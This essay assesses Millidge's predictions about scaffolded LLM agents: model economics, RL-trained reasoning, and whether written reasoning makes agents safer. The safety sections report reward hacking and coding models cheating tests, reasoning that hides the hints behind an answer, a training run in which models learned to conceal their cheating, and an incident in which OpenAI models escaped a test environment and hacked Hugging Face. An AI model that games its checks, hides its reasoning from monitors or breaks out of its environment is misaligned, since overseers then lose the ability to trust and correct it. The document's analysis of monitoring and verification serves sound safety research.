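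Programs have also become easier to move between models, as he expected. Anthropic released a common standard for connecting tools to models in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. Customers do switch models. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, points out that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Much of this must have come from customers replacing one Claude model with the next, which is the easiest kind of move. But Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*, reports that some businesses also left for cheaper open models that quarter. Anthropic tells investors that customers will stay because Claude becomes so much a part of their operations, but Damodaran considers this argument not fully tested.

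### Reasoning moves into the model

In 2023, techniques such as chain of thought and self-correction loops were part of the scaffold. Since late 2024, labs have trained models to reason and check their work without being prompted to, so the model (the cognitive hardware, in Millidge's terms) now does some of what the scaffold (the software) used to do.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek explained how this works when it released its R1 model in January 2025. The model writes a group of answers, say 16, to the same mathematics problem. A simple program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever the reasoning looks like. The training code then compares each reward with those of the rest of the group:

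advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Over many thousands of problems, the habits of reasoning that lead to right answers become more common.

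DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, this way without first showing it examples of good reasoning. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. It also began writing longer answers in which it revisited earlier steps and tried other approaches, much as it would have in a self-correction loop.

Tool use can be trained in the same way. The model writes a request to search the web or run code, the scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. The model is rewarded at the end, for example if the program it wrote passes its tests. OpenAI trained its o3 model, released in April 2025, to decide when to use tools as well as how.

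A scaffold can therefore be much simpler than AutoGPT's, which had to prompt the model for each stage of the work. Today the core of a coding agent can be a short loop that sends the text to the model, runs the tool it calls, adds the output and repeats until the model makes no more calls. Computer chips took over work from software in a similar way. Early personal computers used subroutines for arithmetic on fractions unless the owner bought an extra chip, and in 1989 Intel built the circuits for it into its 486 processor.

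Millidge had expected software to develop faster than models and to become the main place where people outside the labs innovate. Plenty of people do build scaffolds, but many of their inventions lasted only until a lab trained the same behaviour into a model. (The move also affects how far anyone can rely on written reasoning to oversee an agent, which is a question for the next section.)

Scaffolds still make a difference, even with the strongest models. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results from ARC Prize, which runs the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup used for every model, and 100 per cent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

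Both scores came from the same model, so the setup accounts for the difference of almost 30 points. Better models have made a larger difference, however. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that frontier models scored under 1 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. The result is also evidence against setups being easy to move between models, because the best score needed a setup made for one company's models.

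### Model makers as chipmakers

Millidge compared model makers to chipmakers, so he expected a few large companies with enormous fixed costs to compete fairly fiercely. He thought they would never earn the very high margins of software companies.

Millidge was right about the number of leading labs. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest models available to the public, with Meta and several Chinese labs behind them. Competition is also fierce. Armstrong (2026), in *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 but by only about 45 per cent in the third. Armstrong attributes part of the slowdown to rivals, as does Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

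The expected fixed costs also exist, though in a different form. Intel built its own factories, while Anthropic has mostly rented its computing power and spent only $482 million on capital investment in the first half of 2026. But Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion in contracts for future computing, and Anthropic cannot cancel about 70 per cent of that, even if it does not need the capacity. Many of its customers, by contrast, pay by usage and make no multi-year commitment, according to Fried (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*.

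Margins are harder to judge, because companies and journalists measure different things. A gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a product, and software companies often keep 70 to 80 per cent or more. For a model maker, the main direct cost is the computing used to answer customers' requests. Training usually counts as research, not as a direct cost, so a company can have a high gross margin and still lose money.

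OpenAI's margin varies widely depending on the measure. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* puts it at about 70 per cent in October 2025, subtracting only the server costs of paying users. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates about 30 per cent for GPT-5. OpenAI's gross margin was 39 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, up from 33, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* reports that after research and other costs, OpenAI lost $1.22 for every dollar of revenue that quarter, even without counting stock-based pay.

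Anthropic's accounts became public on 26 October 2026 with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before it sells shares on the stock market. They look much better than OpenAI's:

| Company and quarter | What the margin leaves out of revenue | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Q1 2026 | Direct costs | 39% |
| OpenAI, Q1 2026 | Nearly all costs, but not stock-based pay | −122% |
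| Anthropic, Q2 2026 | All computing, including training | 52% |
| Anthropic, Q2 2026 | All operating costs | 8% |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | All computing, including training | 42% |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | Operating costs, after adjustments | 11% |

Sacra cautions that subtracting computing costs from revenue does not give Anthropic's gross margin, because those costs cover more than serving customers. Its gross margin for the second quarter should therefore be above 52 per cent, unless it has other large direct costs. PitchBook's *Q2 2026 Anthropic the S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), published before the accounts, estimated 44 per cent, which was probably too low. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a much higher figure of 85 per cent. If that is what remains after the cost of serving customers, Anthropic spent about $1.7 billion of its $5.6 billion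 computing bill for the quarter on serving them and the rest on training and research.

In that case Millidge was wrong about gross margins, at least for Anthropic, since an 85 per cent margin is as high as a very good software company's. He has been right about overall profit so far. Anthropic cannot easily save money by training less, because its customers leave old models within months. Armstrong thinks film studios are a better comparison than software companies, since a studio depends on its next film. Chipmakers face the same pressure, but their products usually keep selling for more than six months.

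Anthropic also differs from Intel in that it sells the scaffold together with the model, whereas Millidge had expected hardware and software to separate more and more clearly. Much of the company's growth comes from Claude Code, a coding agent. Armstrong reports that business users who don't use Claude Code spend less than $75 a month, while the heaviest 5 per cent of users, who do use it, spend about $1,500.

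The chip industry does not fit his forecast very well. Intel kept about 60 per cent of its revenue as gross margin through most of the 2010s. Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies use and pays others to manufacture them, is far more profitable. It earned $65.3 billion in net income on quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). That is 56 per cent of revenue after all costs and taxes, a margin very few software companies have ever matched. Nvidia has had no equally strong rival for its best chips, whereas Anthropic's customers can choose between several comparable models, some of which are free to download.

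## Does reasoning in text and building from separate parts make agents safer?

Millidge's only remark on safety was that agents at the time tended to "externalise" their thinking by writing it out as text, which he considered good for interpretability and for steering them. He added that this tendency "may reverse". He was replying to a reader of *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers* who thought the machine might one day have to handle more than strings, since images do not convert well into text. Millidge suggested that the parts could pass each other embeddings instead, but said that whether this would work depended on how much of the system's thinking took place inside the model.

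He gave no reasons, but other people were already working some out.

### The case for goals in plain language

Seth Herd, who had spent about 20 years studying how the brain controls its own thinking, made an early version of the case a week after Millidge's essay. He suggested adding a safety goal, such as minimising harm, to the user's goal, and having the scaffold repeat the safety goal in the prompt often enough to keep guiding the work. He thought GPT-4 already weighed ethical goals against practical ones much as a well-informed person does. The scaffold could also run a separate routine that checks each plan before the agent acts on it, and ask a human to step in if a plan might change the agent's goals or remove it from human control. He warned against leaving that judgment entirely to the system.

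Herd expected all this to add little work for developers. An agent that wanders from its user's goal is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so they would have to solve much of the problem anyway. He also warned that the model's text might not match the processing behind it, that the transcripts would be too long for anyone to read, and that the agent's goals might drift as it learned. In a footnote he noted that two of his safety goals conflict. An agent with the goal of never changing its goals has a reason to stop users from inspecting its thoughts, because they might then change its goals.

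In 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made the most detailed argument that language agents are safer. They compared them with agents trained by reinforcement learning, the reward-based method that DeepSeek later used for R1. One of their examples is an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, but they rewarded the agent for hitting targets along the route. It found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, so it never finished. This is called reward misspecification, which means that the reward differs from what the designer wants. They argue that with a language agent, nobody has to turn the goal into a formula. The user can write "Try to win the race", and the model knows enough about races to understand that the boat should finish the course.

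Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is right. Another group trained an agent to open chests with keys, in levels with many chests and few keys. In new levels with few chests and many keys, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. Picking up every key had always helped it open chests in training, so it had learned to treat keys as a goal in themselves. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think a language agent would rarely do this, because its user can explain what the keys are for.

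They also argue that language agents are predictable. A Smallville character stores its beliefs and plans as sentences, and the scaffold determines how those sentences lead to actions. Anyone who reads them can predict the character's behaviour from what it wants and believes, roughly as we predict a person's. A less capable AI could scan the plans and stop the agent if it found an attempt to gain power. The model itself remains a black box, but we can also understand a person's reasons without understanding their neurons.

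To show how much this might matter, they started from an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It gives about a 10 per cent chance that people lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), with catastrophic results, once someone builds it. The estimate multiplies four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lowered three of them in two different ways:

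| Step | Carlsmith | Smaller reduction | Larger reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Some AGI systems seek power | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.325 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | 10% | 1.9% | 0.05% |

The risk falls by a factor of about 5 in one case and 200 in the other. The reductions were chosen to illustrate words like "very substantially", so the table shows what would follow if they are right, but it is not separate evidence for them.

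If the model inside the agent had goals of its own, it might write plans that secretly served them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that the model forgets everything after each call and that nobody tells it that its answers control an agent. They added that any long-term plan would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could read it. A commenter objected that developers would soon train models specifically to act as agents. Kirk-Giannini answered that such a system would be quite different from a language agent as they defined it, and that the existence of less safe designs did not refute their argument.

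That is a fair answer, but it means the argument applies to far fewer of the systems people now use. Labs have since trained their leading models to reason and use tools, as described in the previous section, and most agents run on those models.

Herd anticipated this in 2024. He wrote that he feared scaffolded reasoning would not work quickly and easily enough to become the main approach, though he no longer feared it would fail. If labs trained planning and reasoning into the model by reinforcement learning, he wrote, "a lot of the advantages of language model agents disappear". He considered asking alignment researchers to help make scaffolded reasoning work, which he called a radical proposal. The person he was writing to would have preferred more time before AGI.

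Reinforcement learning brings back the reward formula. A coding model that is rewarded whenever the tests pass is in the same position as the boat, however sensibly the user later words the request.

### Fowler's objections

In a June 2023 post, Stephen Fowler accepted the point about CoastRunners but raised three other concerns. He called his argument speculative and assumed that scaffolded LLMs could lead to AGI.

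Fowler's first concern was that words may not mean the same thing to a model as they do to us, even if nothing has pushed the model to hide anything. Researchers had found "glitch tokens", odd strings that made some GPT-3 models behave erratically, though he noted that newer models no longer had those particular faults. He also worried that harmful material in the training data could give an innocent phrase a bad association. For example, a prompt about Renaissance Italy might make an agent behave like Machiavelli. He reported spending a few hours looking for such a phrase in a simple scaffolded LLM without finding one.

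Ordinary ambiguity seems to be the more serious problem. Fowler cites Dan Neidle's account of asking AutoGPT to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes. Neidle says the agent found them and then tried to report them to the British tax authority. It had understood the request, but he had not specified where it should stop.

Fowler's second concern was open-source development. Programmers copy the scaffolds that impress them, change something and publish the result, so designs evolve. Many programmers care more about money than safety, and an agent that can follow the instruction "make me as much money as possible" is likely to be dangerous. Fowler thought the process might favour bad designs even if nobody wanted them, since designs spread by getting people to copy the code. For example, an agent that slightly exaggerates its own performance might spread further than an honest one. Labs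 now build many popular scaffolds themselves, so customers' choices probably influence which designs spread more than he expected.

His third concern was that cleanly separated modules make self-modification easier. An AI made of one large network would have to work out what its weights do before it could make major improvements to itself. A scaffolded agent has labelled parts, with its goal in one place and its memory in another. This separation helps humans inspect the agent, but it would also help the agent change itself. For example, it might notice that it is using the cheapest version of a database and upgrade, or it might rewrite its own prompts. One commenter replied that designers can withhold the necessary access, but won't necessarily do so.

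Herd agreed with nearly all of this and remained relatively optimistic. He thought readable reasoning was a huge advantage, though no guarantee. The scaffold can send each call to an instance of the model that has not seen the earlier calls, which makes it hard for the model to maintain a hidden agenda. He also doubted that it mattered much whether this was the safest route to AGI, because alignment researchers had little say in which route developers took. His vague estimate of the chance of failure was still 50 per cent.

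### Does the written reasoning show how the model got its answer?

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini knew of early evidence that such reasoning is often unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues had found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for an answer that the prompt had nudged them towards, and never mentioned the nudge. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried similar prompts on GPT-4, did not see the effect, and were "not strongly moved" by this evidence.

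Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) ran a larger test on two models trained to reason, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Each model answered the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer and a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning would mention the hint. Claude's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of these cases and R1's in 39 per cent. With the hint about unauthorised access, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1.

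Claude's reasoning was on average about 1.4 times as long when Claude did not mention the hint as when it did, so the models were not leaving the hint out to save space.

The researchers then trained Claude on harder problems, hoping it would rely more on its written reasoning and so make that reasoning more faithful. Faithfulness improved at first but levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another. In a separate experiment, they rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

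These results count against the claim that one can simply read an agent's reasons from what it writes, but the tasks were an unusually hard test of that claim. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, whereas in a long piece of work it has to write out many of the steps to complete them.

Monitoring has worked better on such tasks. OpenAI researchers showed in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that GPT-4o could detect cheating on coding tasks by stronger models, such as o3-mini, when it read their reasoning. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports on one trick that made failing code appear to pass its tests. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions caught 60 per cent of cases, and one that also read the agent's reasoning caught 95 per cent. This supports Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's hope that a weaker AI could watch a stronger one.

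OpenAI's researchers tried penalising a model during training whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating. They found that light training of this kind helped, but with stronger training the model stopped mentioning cheating and continued some of it.

Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main passage. Over the run, the frequency of words related to cheating fell by 61 per cent, while solutions that looked like cheating became 26 per cent more common. The share of cheats that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

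As a rough illustration, suppose the model cheated 100 times at the start, with 11 cheats unmentioned and 89 mentioned. If cheating grew by 26 per cent, there would be 126 cheats at the end, 46 unmentioned and 80 mentioned. Unmentioned cheating would have about quadrupled, while mentioned cheating would have fallen by only about a tenth. Anyone who judged the run by what the model wrote would have thought it was going well.

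The run was small and not part of any model that Google released, but Google could compare it with a similar run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. In that second run, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely reason the model stopped mentioning its cheats in the first run, though it may not have caused the extra cheating. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

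So reasoning that mentions cheating is good evidence of cheating, but reasoning that doesn't mention it is much weaker evidence of honesty, especially if a developer has trained the model to leave it out. Someone reading an agent's transcript usually can't tell whether the developer has done this.

### Do separate parts stay independent?

One reader of Millidge's essay suggested that a scaffold might be safer than a single model because no part of it would be clever enough to be dangerous. In the reader's example, a very simple component has the goal of taking over the world and uses two language models to plan how. A stop button might work because the component is too simple to understand why it should protect itself. But the component could also query one of the models about protecting itself, so the system as a whole can do whatever its most capable part can do when asked.

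Herd's separate checks depend on the parts not failing together, but they don't require any part to be stupid. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Running the parts as separate calls is also not enough to make them independent, because they can influence each other through the text they share.

A module with a fixed, narrow role, such as one that receives a single plan and answers yes or no, has less opportunity to copy anyone. Herd's fresh instances help for the same reason, but only if the scaffold limits what each one reads.

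If a checker rejects a plan but the scaffold leaves it in shared memory, another agent could still read and imitate it. Meyerson and colleagues' million-step system shows that a scaffold can strictly limit what each call reads, which suited the puzzle it was solving. But a safety checker has to read the plan it is checking, so a scaffold can't isolate it as completely.

### Millidge on reward hacking

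In August 2026 Millidge published an essay on reward hacking, which is when a model earns its reward in ways the developer did not want. He prefers the older term, reward misspecification, because he thinks the model is doing exactly what its training rewards. He calls reward hacking the first potentially serious kind of misalignment we have seen.

His main example is an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. By his account, the models' task was impossible because the files they needed were missing. They had no way to report this, and the program that scored them did not detect it. The models discussed the hacking in fairly plain English, but almost nobody was monitoring what they wrote, so nobody read their reasoning in time for it to make a difference.

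Millidge expects monitors that read a model's reasoning to catch a lot of obvious cheating. But once a monitor's verdict affects the reward, training also pushes the model towards cheating that the monitor misses. He thinks patching hacks one at a time will eventually fail because models keep getting better at finding new ones.

He proposes a training system made of several parts that check each other. The model can appeal if a task is impossible or the scoring is wrong, and must provide evidence that a separate judge can check. To discourage frivolous appeals, it also states how likely the appeal is to succeed, and training scores that forecast:

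penalty = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the appeal succeeds and 0 if it fails. If an appeal has a 20 per cent chance of success, a model that reports 90 per cent gets an average penalty of 0.65, while one that reports 20 per cent gets 0.16. Exaggerating therefore raises the average penalty. Millidge would also force the model to appeal at random moments, so that it could not avoid the scoring by never appealing.

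When the task is over, a verifier looks for cheating, and the model separately writes a "confession", an idea he takes from OpenAI. Training rewards an honest confession even if the model cheated. It has to keep that reward apart from the one for the task, or the model might learn to cheat in order to have something to confess. What happens next depends on the two reports:

| Verifier reports cheating | Model confesses | Next step |
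|---|---|---|
| No | No | The model gets its reward, but a small random share of cases go to an expensive audit |
| Yes | No | A second verifier checks; if it agrees, training penalises the missing confession |
| No | Yes | A second verifier checks; if it agrees, training penalises the first verifier |
| Yes | Yes | A second verifier checks that the reports match; training rewards both and penalises the cheating |

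Millidge wants the verifiers to have different training histories, so that they are less likely to share blind spots. He also wants to keep an archive of past hacks that the model cannot see. He says he has more or less reinvented the legal system, with appeals, evidence and higher courts.

The essay reports no experiments, and Millidge calls it speculative. He admits that the second verifier can also be wrong, and that the system would not stop a model that understood it and was scheming against it. He aims to make cheating harder than doing the task properly, and thinks such checks can improve a lot before they reach their limits. He points out that in the OpenAI case, any language model could have alerted the developers that hacking another company was wrong, if the training system had queried one.
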